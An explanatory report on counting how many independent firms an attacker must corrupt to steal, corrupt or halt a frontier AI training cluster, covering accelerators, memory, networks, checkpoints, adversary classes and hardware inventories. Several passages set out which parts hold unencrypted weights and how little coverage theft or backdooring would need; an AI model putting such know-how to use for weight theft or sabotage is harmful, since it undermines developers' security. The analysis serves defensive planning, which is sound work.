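# Counting independent points of trust behind a frontier AI training cluster

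## What a training cluster is made of and what it means to trust its makers

A training cluster is a group of servers, sometimes many thousands, that work together to adjust the numbers inside an AI model, called its weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. A frontier cluster, one large enough to train the most capable models of its day, depends on specialised chips that no AI developer makes entirely by itself. Other firms design, fabricate, package and assemble the hardware, often in several countries, and the developer has limited means of checking that each piece does only what its specification describes. Counting independent points of trust means finding how many separate parties would have to be dishonest, or have intruders inside them, before altered hardware could compromise the whole cluster.

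### The parts, and where the weights are

Accelerators do the arithmetic of training. They are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), that multiply large tables of numbers very quickly. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside each accelerator in the same package. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists training data, weights and gradients among the data held in accelerator memory during training. A gradient records, for each weight, how the model's error would change if that weight changed a little.

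A very fast network links the accelerators within a rack, and a slower one, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, links the racks. Switch chips forward the traffic on both. A network interface card (NIC) connects a server to the cluster's network. A data processing unit (DPU) is essentially a NIC with its own processors, which take over networking, storage and security work from the server's main processor.

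In outline, a training step begins with each accelerator using the weights to make predictions on its own batch of data, comparing them with the right answers and computing gradients. The accelerators pool their gradients over the network, and an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, updates the weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the memory this takes for each weight: two bytes for the low-precision copy used in the arithmetic, four for the gradient, four for the precise main copy that the optimizer updates, and eight for the optimizer's running averages, or 18 bytes in total. For a model of 1.2 trillion weights, the largest of the paper's regular configurations, one full set would take 21.6 terabytes, and the low-precision copy alone would take 2.4 terabytes. No accelerator has that much memory,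 so the training software splits the model across many machines. Each accelerator holds only a fragment, but if one firm designed every accelerator in the cluster, its products together hold the whole model.

Pieces of the weights also move between accelerators during training. In the system that Tao and colleagues built, each accelerator keeps its working copy in place, but the precise main copies are divided among several accelerators, which must exchange weights after every update to rebuild the working copies. The method they replaced gathers each layer's full weights just before using them and discards them afterwards, many times within one step. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a scheme that divides some weights among GPUs in different 72-GPU groups, each with its own fast network, so weights cross the slower network between groups. Under schemes like this, NICs and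 switch chips carry the weights as well as the gradients.

Operators also save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state, so that they do not lose weeks of work to a fault. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) describes the usual path: the accelerators reassemble the weights from their pieces and copy them to the main processor's memory, and the server writes them to disk. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the weights typically end up in one consolidated file, while each GPU writes only its own shard of the optimizer's state. In the training system of *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a full checkpoint takes 923 gigabytes and is written to the training server's local drives in about 70 seconds, and a separate copy of the weights for running the model takes about 225 gigabytes. Some systems, such as *Miles v0.1* (2026), can also keep the optimizer's state on disk between checkpoints and load it one portion at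 a time, because that state, in which the paper includes the precise main weights, usually fills more HBM than anything else. So the main processor, its memory and the storage drives also handle a complete model, although they do little of the arithmetic.

Encryption can reduce the trust that some of these parts require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, calls for data to arrive encrypted and be decrypted only inside the accelerator. Switches and NICs would then carry encrypted traffic, so their makers could still interrupt a run but would struggle to read the model. Current commercial accelerators fall short of these requirements, according to the draft. Even a chip that met them all would hold the weights unencrypted in its compute cores and memory while it worked, which leaves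 the makers of accelerators and HBM in the most sensitive position.

### One chip from design to rack

Engineers at the firm designing an accelerator write a description of its circuits, using ready-made blocks licensed from other firms for standard functions, and turn it into a physical layout with software from specialist vendors. Any of these parties could in principle change what the chip does, and the change would appear in every copy. The designing firm usually also writes the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system, and can issue new versions for years after the sale.

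A mask shop turns the layout into stencils called photomasks. A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other firms, uses them to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. At this stage, chips on some or all of the wafers could differ from the design because of deliberate alteration or a process run badly enough to shorten the chips' life.

Next, the foundry or a separate assembly house packages the finished chip with its HBM stacks, which come from a memory maker that has its own design and fabrication stages. The packager determines what physically goes into the package, and whoever runs the tests determines which units pass.

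A board assembler then solders the package to a circuit board along with power circuitry and supporting chips. The server's own board carries a baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson write that it applies firmware updates, changes startup settings and runs independently of the operating system. A board assembler could in principle substitute or add a component, or load unapproved firmware. Finally, a rack integrator installs boards, NICs, switches and cables, tests the result and hands it to a shipper. The integrator has access to the complete machine, including its settings, until the machine leaves the building.

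A change at the design stage affects every unit built from that design, and so every cluster that uses one. An integrator can affect only the racks it builds, but it may know which customer will receive them, which a mask shop usually doesn't.

SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, published an account of a talk by Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm that traces much the same chain as far as the packaged chip and its distributors. He concluded that no single company can see all of it. He also called hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuits, a real and growing threat that standard tests may miss, although SEMI's account names no incident. Accidental defects provide better evidence about the tests. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests and go on to return wrong results without any error message. Tests that miss accidental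 defects give weak assurance against deliberately hidden changes. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupting a model, inserting a backdoor into it and extracting information as things a tampered accelerator might be used for.

### Points of trust, actors and common-mode failures

A point of trust is an actor whose honesty and competence the security of the cluster depends on. An operator may never have heard of the firm that packages its accelerators, but still depends on it because no later check would reliably catch a bad part. Competence matters because an honest firm with an intruder in its design network can ship the same altered chip as a dishonest one. Security engineers have an older term, the trusted computing base, for everything that must behave correctly for a system to be secure. The Foundation for American Innovation's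 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* counts accelerator cards, NICs, DPUs, switches and all of their firmware as additions to it.

In this report, an actor is a single firm unless the text specifies a site, a crew or a government. The choice of unit matters because a firm with three factories is one actor if its head office can order a change at all of them, and perhaps three if it cannot.

In a common-mode failure, or common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes a service that keeps its critical data on three servers in three separate racks. The operator expects the service to survive the loss of any two servers. But all three racks connect through one switch, so if that switch fails, all three servers become unreachable and the service goes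 down.

Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that disabled a local power source and its backup generator, taking down the Amazon and Microsoft clouds in that region for many hours. Customers who had rented from both companies as insurance still depended on a single power supply. They could hardly have known, since cloud providers do not normally disclose such details. Zhai also cites an estimate by Google that close to 37% of failures within its global storage system were truly correlated. That percentage covers accidents and does not measure how often an attacker would succeed. But deliberate attacks can exploit the same kind of shared dependency, and an attacker, unlike a storm, can look for the shared part and target it.

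### Why a list of suppliers gives the wrong number

Suppose a developer buys chips from ten designers, but one foundry fabricates all of them. That foundry handles every chip in the cluster, so an attacker may need to corrupt only that foundry, even though the purchasing records list ten firms. Now suppose one firm designs the accelerators, the NICs, the switch chips and seven other parts. A parts list would have ten entries, but there is only one designer to corrupt.

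A count of suppliers can also mislead when the suppliers are fully independent. Suppose ten suppliers share nothing and each makes a different part that the cluster needs. An attacker who only wants to halt training might need just one of them. Guo and Tomlinson note that a single failed server can set off a cascade that stops a run of several weeks. An eleventh supplier of another essential part would add one more party able to stop training and would provide no protection. Extra suppliers help only where an attacker needs several of them at once.

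For connections between secure sites, Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires two network encryptors in series from different suppliers, so that if one has a flaw, the other still protects the traffic. This design is sound unless the two suppliers buy the same security chip or use the same factory, in which case the second device may add much less protection than it seems to. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for due diligence on fourth- and fifth-party suppliers (a supplier's own suppliers and the firms that supply them), which could reveal such sharing. They ask for a diverse supply base only "where feasible", and for compensating measures where the market offers too few suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson call the AI hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, so the exception may apply often.

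### Where the concern comes from

People worried about tampered chips before modern AI, but the AI industry's current form of that worry was shaped most by one report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND. The report drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights in nine categories, one of which was supply chain attacks. The experts' estimates of how feasible supply chain attacks were varied widely. The report also set out five levels of security. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), called for strong limits on hardware providers, such as buying only from an extremely reliable source or developing the hardware in-house. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

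Later work has tried to make SL5 possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called on the US Commerce Department to map AI hardware component by component from factory to data center, including shipping routes and parts that have only one source. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also called on governments to map dependencies on components made in China. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brought together engineers from frontier AI laboratories, government security specialists and data center companies, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the Task Force. In July 2026 NIST held a workshop with sessions on that draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. The same month, Guo and Tomlinson published an analysis that covered only the computing environment and left the supply chain as a whole to a separate effort.

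These documents do not all cover the same threats. RAND restricted its analysis to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excluded sabotage of the model and interruption of service. Thiergart and colleagues want protection against all of these, which means considering more firms. For example, a switch maker whose chips carry only encrypted traffic has little chance of stealing the model but a good chance of stopping the run.

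## Decide which compromise is being counted

The number of actors an attacker would need depends on the attacker's goal, the coverage that goal requires, and who the attacker is, so the person counting has to choose all three first. Coverage is the share of a given part, in one cluster or in a developer's whole fleet, that an actor has designed, made or handled. The goal matters because an actor can be relevant to one attack and not another. For example, a maker of switch chips that carry only encrypted traffic belongs in a count of who could stop a training run, but hardly in a count of who could steal the model.

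An attacker could aim to steal the weights, corrupt training or stop it. These goals correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the security objectives that Thiergart and colleagues set in their draft SL5 standard. Some of the draft's other requirements already depend on the attacker's goal. For example, it applies different US government construction rules for secure facilities depending on whether the operator is guarding only against theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also against sabotage.

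### Theft needs one complete copy

A thief needs to steal the weights only once, and copies from other machines would add almost nothing. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen frontier model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so a thief with one copy and some rented chips could use the model without restriction.

A hypothetical model of 2 trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a server maker's specification for a current Nvidia rack, lists 279 gigabytes of HBM for each of the 72 GPUs and about 20 terabytes for the whole rack. One rack could hold five copies of the model. A single copy would fit on fifteen GPUs, or four of the rack's eighteen compute trays. Fifteen GPUs are 0.015% of a cluster of 100,000.

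A rack has less room to spare during training. At the 18 bytes per weight that Tao and colleagues listed for the full training state, the same model takes 36 terabytes, which fills most of two racks. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance, describes the usual arrangement in large clusters, where each group of GPUs splits one complete copy of the model, called a replica, and many groups train side by side on different data. With 144 GPUs to a group, a cluster of 100,000 has about 694 groups, each with its own copy of the weights. An actor that handled the two racks of a single group would have handled a full copy, with coverage of about 0.14%.

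The figure rises if the actor's GPUs sit at random places in the cluster. Each GPU holds one of 144 fragments, and 694 GPUs hold the same fragment. An actor that handled a share *f* of all GPUs would miss a particular fragment with probability (1 − *f*)^694. At *f* = 0.1%, it would miss about half of the fragments. At 1%, or 1,000 GPUs, it would have an 87% chance of holding all of them. So an integrator that builds whole racks needs less coverage than a test house that sees a scattered sample of chips, but both need very little. A firm that designed every accelerator has hundreds of times more coverage than it needs.

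A thief who has the weights must still get them out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical cap on the bandwidth leaving the area where the weights are, so that a copy could not get out even if other defences failed. Where such a cap works, the thief must also control a way out, which may raise the count. In other clusters, it is cautious to assume that any part that handles unencrypted weights could be used to send them out. This assumption is less realistic for some firms than for others. An HBM stack, for example, has no network connection of its own, so its maker might well need help.

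### Corruption may need very little, but the evidence is about accidents

An attacker who corrupts training may want to make the model worse. A more ambitious attacker may want to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Researchers' knowledge of coverage comes from chips that fail by accident, and it applies mainly to attacks meant to make the model worse.

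Silent data corruption is when a chip returns a wrong result without any error signal. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated it on sixteen Nvidia H100 GPUs. They trained two small language models, of 124 million and 355 million weights, from scratch 7,664 times, each time with one simulated defect in one GPU. They drew the error patterns from simulations of the H100's circuit design. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the configuration, ended within 1% of a healthy run's score, and the rest crashed or finished with a worse model. For the smaller model in one common number format, 16.7% of runs crashed and 11.0% finished worse. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. When the defect struck at every opportunity, the median run in that format had a perplexity of 28.58, against 28.54 for a healthy run, but the worst twentieth of runs had a perplexity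 of 192 or more.

The healthy GPUs offer some protection because the cluster averages gradients across all GPUs. In a sixteen-GPU test, the faulty one supplies a sixteenth of the average. In the hypothetical cluster above, one group out of 694 supplies about 0.14%. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm, which they attributed partly to this averaging. Errors earlier in the calculation did more harm. A single value can still distort the average if it is extreme enough, which is one reason training software often clips large gradients.

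In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues tested fifteen servers that a cloud provider had pulled out of service for giving wrong results. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the loss (the model's running error score) was nearly identical on the two machines while the weights drifted steadily apart. When they trained an existing model further on reading questions, one faulty server produced a model that got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model scored about 91%. The loss on the faulty server had spiked close to the end, leaving no time to recover. Most of the other faulty servers produced models about as good as the healthy one's. These results probably overstate the danger to a large cluster, because each faulty server trained a whole model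 by itself, with no healthy machines to dilute its errors.

An error's initial size is a poor predictor of the damage it does. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting harm. Frontier developers regularly encounter such faults, and Meta and Google both finished training their models despite them. Ma and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

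So one altered accelerator might damage a model, though probably not reliably in a cluster of 100,000. Because an attacker could choose the accelerator's errors, the accident rates are more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it. None of these experiments tested whether hardware faults could produce a chosen behaviour, so a count for backdoors should record the required coverage as unknown rather than assume it is large.

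The corruption must also go unnoticed. An operator that spots it can remove the machine and return to an earlier checkpoint, and the attacker will only have delayed training.

### Stoppage depends on how long and how much

An attacker needs to compromise almost none of the cluster to stop training briefly. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training systems, a single GPU failure can halt an entire job, which then resumes from its last checkpoint. Such failures often happen by accident. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers from Meta and other organisations, reports that failures and slow recovery left only 44% of the time for effective training when every GPU had to be healthy at once. The engineers then changed the software so that a failure took only one group of GPUs offline while the others carried on. The stall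 after a failure fell from ten minutes to three, and effective training time rose to 80%.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports a better result on a smaller cluster, with up to 97% effective training time over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. This means interruptions took up about three days in all. ByteDance's system keeps spare machines running and checks them in advance so that they can replace any that fail.

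An attacker with a handful of altered chips could therefore cause a few more of the interruptions that operators already handle. To keep a cluster down for weeks, the attacker would have to disable more machines than the operator has spares for, or a part that every group depends on, such as the network. To stop a whole fleet, the attacker would have to do this in every cluster.

Suppose a developer has three clusters of equal size and buys the accelerators for each from a different designer. Any one of those designers might stop a third of the developer's training. Stopping all of it would take all three designers, but a single firm that supplied an essential part to every cluster could do it alone. Whoever does the count has to specify how much training the attacker must stop and for how long, because the count for stopping a third of it for an afternoon will differ from the count for stopping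 all of it for a month. A count for theft needs no duration, because the developer cannot take back a stolen copy.

### Any-one and all-of systems

Once the goal and coverage are fixed, the next step is to work out how the actors combine. An any-one system fails if any one of its trusted actors is corrupt. An all-of system fails only if every one of them is. With two firms, A and B, the possibilities are these:

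| Firm A | Firm B | Any-one system | All-of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | safe | safe |
| corrupt | honest | compromised | safe |
| honest | corrupt | compromised | safe |
| corrupt | corrupt | compromised | compromised |

Adding a firm makes an any-one system more likely to fail and an all-of system less likely to. Suppose that each firm has a 5% chance of being corrupt and that these chances are independent, which is often doubtful. With *n* firms, an any-one system fails with probability 1 − 0.95^*n* and an all-of system with probability 0.05^*n*. For three firms, the probabilities are about 14% and one in 8,000. The smallest sufficient set has one member in an any-one system of any size and three in the three-firm all-of system.

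A thief can steal the weights by compromising any one of the parts that handle them unencrypted, from the accelerator and its HBM to the storage drives, and can choose the easiest. Buying the HBM from a firm other than the accelerator's designer gives the thief one more firm to try, and an honest memory maker doesn't prevent a dishonest chip designer from stealing the weights.

Separate clusters form an all-of system for total stoppage, provided that each can train without the others and they share no supplier. But if the developer keeps a copy of the same model in all three clusters, the fleet is an any-one system for theft, and each new vendor adds another place from which the weights could leak. Adding a vendor then makes total stoppage harder but theft easier, and a single number for "supplier diversity" can't show both effects. A developer that kept its most valuable weights in one cluster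 would avoid most of the added risk of theft.

The logic can reverse even within a single link. The draft SL5 standard puts two encryptors on links between secure sites. They are an all-of system for theft, because an attacker must defeat both to read the traffic, but an attacker who wants to cut the link needs only one of them to fail.

### The adversary sets the acceptable count

The number that comes out of this exercise is good or bad only in relation to an attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the size of the operation they can mount. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later report on protecting research methods, kept the same definitions:

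| Class | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited professional skill | days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | one capable professional | weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | months | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100, with state resources | a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money but more access. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack physical access and manufacturing relationships, would find the hardware supply chain much harder to compromise than software. Against these attackers, a single point of trust may be quite acceptable if it is a large, well-run chip firm.

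The SL5 draft assumes a different adversary. Thiergart and colleagues describe it in OC5 terms, as an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure and access built up over decades. They expect states to want frontier models for themselves or want to keep rivals from having them, so the count should include compromises that could stop training as well as those that could let someone steal the model.

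The attacker's budget stays large even when divided among several firms, so dividing it gives little reassurance when setting the acceptable count. If the attacker must corrupt three firms, each still faces more than 300 experts and $333 million. With ten firms, each faces 100 experts and $100 million, which is as many people as OC4 and ten times the money. RAND adds that one more attack costs a state far less than developing the full capability, because the state reuses its tools and infrastructure. The attacker may also have gained access to some suppliers before the developer ordered its first chip.

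Each extra firm gives the attacker another chance to fail or get caught. How much this helps depends on how well each firm can resist. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches, so a 5% chance of compromise looks far too optimistic for a firm facing OC5. If each firm independently has a 50% chance of being compromised, an all-of system of three firms fails one time in eight, and it takes seven firms to get below 1%. At 90% each, a three-firm system fails 73% of the time.

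A count of one is therefore too low for SL5 whatever the attacker's goal, since the whole operation could concentrate on a single firm. A count of two stops an attacker who has already corrupted one firm and cannot corrupt another. A count of three leaves a margin in case the attacker can. Choosing three is a judgement, and a higher count would be better, but there are not seven independent makers of frontier accelerators to buy from. Defenders will also have to make each firm harder to corrupt and altered hardware easier to find. RAND points out that the developer's own government is a harder case, and it may be able to give orders to several firms at once.

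### One sentence for every count

Anyone who publishes a count should be able to put it in this form:

*To achieve [goal, with its extent and duration] in [cluster or fleet], which requires [coverage of named parts], [adversary] must corrupt at least [number] [firms, sites, crews or governments].*

For the theft case, the sentence might read, "Copying the complete weights from one single-vendor cluster requires altered accelerators throughout one replica, so an OC5 attacker must corrupt at least one firm," which lets a reader who disagrees see which part to dispute.

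Published claims often leave some of the blanks empty. Thiergart and colleagues advise operators to diversify suppliers to "eliminate single points of failure" but do not say there what kind of failure they mean. Elsewhere they connect multiple suppliers with availability, so stoppage is probably their main concern. For a developer that splits its fleet evenly between two accelerator designers, a complete version would be: "To stop all training across the fleet for a month, which requires disabling the accelerators in both halves, an OC5 attacker must corrupt at least two accelerator designers." The claim has to specify "accelerator designers" because, if one foundry made both designers' chips, the attacker would need to corrupt only that firm. For theft, corrupting one designer would be enough despite the split.

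IAPS warned that dependence on data center components made in China creates lasting openings for supply chain attacks and is also a chokepoint that adversaries can exploit. These are separate threats and need separate counts. An adversary that uses the chokepoint refuses to ship parts, which delays new clusters and repairs, though a running cluster keeps going until its spares run out. That belongs in a count of who can cut off supply. An adversary that attacks through the supply chain ships altered parts, and what it can achieve depends on the part. Suppose that one factory owner in China makes all of a cluster's power supplies, which normally handle no model data. The corrected claim would be: "To stop this cluster for a week, which requires disabling the power supplies in most of its racks, an OC5 attacker must corrupt at least one firm." To claim that the same dependence exposes the weights,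 IAPS would have to name a Chinese-made part that handles them unencrypted.

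## List the parts and pick out the ones that matter

The coverage part of such a claim requires a list of what the cluster contains. Nvidia publishes one for clusters of one to eight GB300 racks. *Appendix B* of its reference design, a plan that buyers can copy, gives the quantities at each size. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 174 copies of the eight-rack version. The quantities inside the racks would grow in proportion, but the network outside them would grow faster because larger networks need more layers of switches.

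| Part | Eight GB300 racks | One GB300 rack | One Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 576 | 72 | 72 |
| HBM stacks | 4,608 | 576 | 576 |
| CPUs | 288 | 36 | 36 |
| NVLink switch chips | 144 | 18 | 36 |
| NICs | 576 | 72 | 144 |
| DPUs | 144 | 18 | 18 |
| Power supply units | 384 | 48 | 24 |
| Management switches | 16 | 2 | not listed |
| Ethernet switches | 55 | outside the rack | outside the rack |
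| Optical modules | 3,588 | depends on the network | depends on the network |

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's newer generation. NVLink is the fast network inside each rack. In the GB300 design, the CPUs are Nvidia's Grace processors, the NICs are ConnectX-8s and the DPUs are BlueField-3s. The 55 Ethernet switches are SN5600s. Of these, 44 link GPUs in different racks and 11 carry storage and outside traffic.

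Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* lists nine NVLink switch trays per rack with two chips in each, which makes 144 chips in eight racks. Nvidia gives the amount of HBM but not the number of stacks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says the new GPU keeps the eight-stack layout of its predecessor, the GPU in the GB300 racks, so eight of those racks have 4,608 stacks.

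Nvidia's two pages give different memory totals for the four GPUs in a compute tray, 720 gigabytes on one and 1,152 on the other. GIGABYTE's *DLB2-CB3*, a datasheet for that firm's GB300 rack, confirms the higher figure, listing 288 gigabytes per GPU. Each memory stack holds 36 gigabytes, so an inventory based on the lower figure would have listed five stacks per GPU instead of eight and missed more than 1,700 across the cluster. Each row of an inventory should therefore include its source and date.

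Nvidia's lists have fourteen lines for optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back at the ends of fibre cables. The lines total 3,588 modules, of which 216 are in storage and customer equipment outside the cluster. That leaves 3,372, or about six per GPU. The network between racks that carries weights and gradients uses 2,304 of them.

The lists have gaps. Nvidia counts the links to the storage servers, where checkpoints may end up, but not the parts inside those servers. It specifies twelve management servers and lets the buyer choose Intel or Nvidia processors for them, so two clusters built to the same design can depend on different firms. Nvidia tells buyers to get exact part numbers from their server maker.

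### What Vera Rubin changes

*엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a December report for the Korean outlet iNews24, put shipments at more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. A thousand racks contain 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could come from about six weeks of production. One bad production run could then affect a large share of the cluster, so lot numbers and production dates are worth recording.

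A rack has the same number of GPUs, CPUs and HBM stacks as before, but twice as many NVLink switch chips and NICs. Some parts have also moved, which changes what their makers could do. In a GB300 rack, each GPU connects directly to its NIC. Chu and colleagues write that a Rubin GPU reaches its NICs through the CPU, so traffic to GPUs in other racks now passes through the CPU. The new BlueField-4 DPU can also control the eight NICs in its tray that serve the network between GPUs. BlueField-3 handled mainly storage and outside traffic, so the DPU's maker could now affect much more of the cluster's traffic.

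Chu and colleagues expect most of the biggest cloud companies to replace that DPU with a module of their own or a plain NIC. Nvidia also lets customers substitute the power delivery and management modules, but nothing else in the compute tray. So an operator can't copy the DPU row from Nvidia's design without checking what its own racks contain.

Some optical modules may stop appearing in purchasing records because some newer switches have the optical parts built into the same package as the switch chip. NVIDIA announced in June 2026 that these switches were in production, though Chu and colleagues had expected the version with separate modules to be more common. In a network shaped like the eight-rack GB300 design, 1,728 of the 2,304 modules between racks plug into switches. Built-in optics would remove those 1,728 from the parts list, but the cluster would still depend on the firms that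 make the optical parts.

### Four tests for each row

A rack has too many parts to trace them all. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's own figures for one Vera Rubin rack, 1.3 million components and roughly 1,300 chips. Four questions help decide which parts are worth tracing. The first two, whether the part handles weights unencrypted and whether it can send data out of the cluster, bear on theft. The third, whether it can change the results of training, bears on corruption. The fourth, whether every rack contains it or depends on it, bears mostly on stoppage.

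The table below applies the tests to a GB300 cluster with unencrypted networks. A "yes" describes the part's position and is not evidence that anyone has misused it.

| Part | Handles weights unencrypted | Can send data out | Can change results | Every rack needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HBM stack | yes | not alone | yes | yes |
| CPU | yes, in checkpoints | yes | yes | yes |
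| NVLink switch chip | yes | not alone | yes | yes |
| NIC | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DPU | yes, in checkpoints | yes | yes | yes |
| Ethernet switch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Optical module | yes | not alone | yes | yes |
| Local drive | yes, in checkpoints | not alone | yes | yes |
| Management controller | not normally | yes | yes, through firmware | yes |
| Management switch | not normally | yes | indirectly | yes |
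| Power supply unit | no | no | not directly | yes |

Without encryption, the power parts are the only ones the tests rule out for both theft and corruption. The management controllers are easy to overlook because they do no training work. Nvidia's design has one for each server and another on each BlueField unit, so eight racks and the twelve management servers contain at least 300.

How much encryption shortens the list depends on where it happens. The ConnectX-8 can encrypt traffic in hardware with either of two standard protocols, IPsec or MACsec. IPsec can protect data all the way from one NIC to another, so the Ethernet switches and optical modules between them can't read it. MACsec usually protects a single link, and the switch at the end of that link decrypts the data before sending it on. MACsec therefore removes the optical modules from the theft count but not the switches. Neither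 protocol removes the NIC, which has the data before encrypting it, or the NVLink switch chips, which are on a different network.

Thiergart and colleagues call for encryption inside the accelerator. It would extend to the links inside the rack and detect any change to data in transit, so NICs, DPUs, drives and switches could not alter the weights unnoticed. This may reduce speed. Nvidia's NVLink switch chips do arithmetic on data as it passes through, such as adding up gradients, and they can't usefully do this on encrypted data without the keys. The operator would have to give up that feature or trust the switch chips with the keys.

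Even then, the theft list for a GB300 cluster would include the CPU as well as the GPU and its HBM. The GB300 uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that these rely on a protected area of the CPU to keep other software out of GPU memory and to check the code that runs there.

The power parts matter for stoppage, and a maker's share of the units affects whether it could cause one. Nvidia's GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts and has 48 power supply units of 5.5 kilowatts each. It needs 26 of them at full load, so a maker would have to disable 23 (48%) to push the rack below full power. GIGABYTE's datasheet lists six power shelves, compared with Nvidia's eight. If each shelf also holds six units, the rack has 36, and disabling 11 (31%) would be enough. These figures assume that the remaining units share the load evenly. A rack that is short of power might only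 slow down.

Power parts are also worth checking, because they may be less simple than they look. NVIDIA lists 71 copper management cables per rack but doesn't say what each one plugs into. If one plugs into a power shelf, the shelf probably has its own controller and firmware, which should get a separate row.

Every row in the table passes the test for being in every rack, because Nvidia's design repeats the same rack. The test becomes useful once the operator splits a row by maker. If two firms supply the optical modules, for example, one firm's modules might be in only half of the racks. That could rule out the firm stopping the whole cluster, but not theft, for which two racks can be enough.

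### How far down an inventory goes

A bill of materials is the usual way to list a product's parts in layers. *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives suppliers and buyers a common, voluntary format. Each assembly has a sheet listing its parts, and any part that is itself an assembly gets its own sheet. For a Vera Rubin compute tray, the first sheet would have a single line for the BlueField-4 module. The module's sheet would list a Grace processor, a network chip, memory, a solid-state drive and a management controller from Aspeed, a supplier that would not appear on the first sheet.

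For chips, the format separates the firm that supplies the chip from the foundry that made it, and has fields for the particular factory and for the firm that assembled and tested the chip. That is close to what a count needs. But CISA assigns the fields for lot numbers and for each supplier's share of a component, which is the coverage figure, only to availability questions and not to security questions. Someone counting points of trust should ask for both the availability fields and the security fields.

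The framework also records who provides a component's firmware but does not cover where that firmware came from. Its appendix lists harder problems. Suppliers write the same name in different ways, so the chip packager ASE may also appear as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, and counting these as two firms would overstate the number of independent actors by one. CISA leaves open how a buyer can verify a bill of materials and what right a customer has to receive one. It has since moved its announcement of the framework to an archive, with a notice that the contents may not reflect current policy.

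The draft SL5 standard bases its supplier inventory on contracts. The inventory text, taken from NIST, covers tier-one suppliers, meaning those the operator buys from directly. Each entry records the purchase, what the supplier provides, which system uses it and how critical it is. Thiergart and colleagues add guidance recommending a comprehensive inventory of "all suppliers", which could mean more than tier one, but they do not say how many tiers. An operator that bought finished racks from one server maker might meet the narrower reading with a single entry for thousands of chips.

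The draft also requires prime contractors to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors. This could improve how the subcontractors behave, but the operator wouldn't learn who they are from this rule alone.

### Recording what nobody will tell you

Below tier one, an operator usually can't find out which firm made the HBM on a particular GPU, which factory processed the wafer, who packaged the chip, or whose licensed circuit blocks are in the design. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin's supply chain as hundreds of partners with more than 350 factories in 30 countries, and the operator may have a contract with only one of those partners.

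An unknown maker should still have a row. The row should show whom the operator asked, when, and whether the supplier refused to answer or did not know, because a refusal might yield to a better contract and ignorance won't. It should also name the possible makers if there are only a few. An invented entry for the eight-rack cluster could read:

*HBM stacks, 4,608. Maker unknown: the server maker declined to say in March. Candidates: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron. Counted as one firm with full coverage.*

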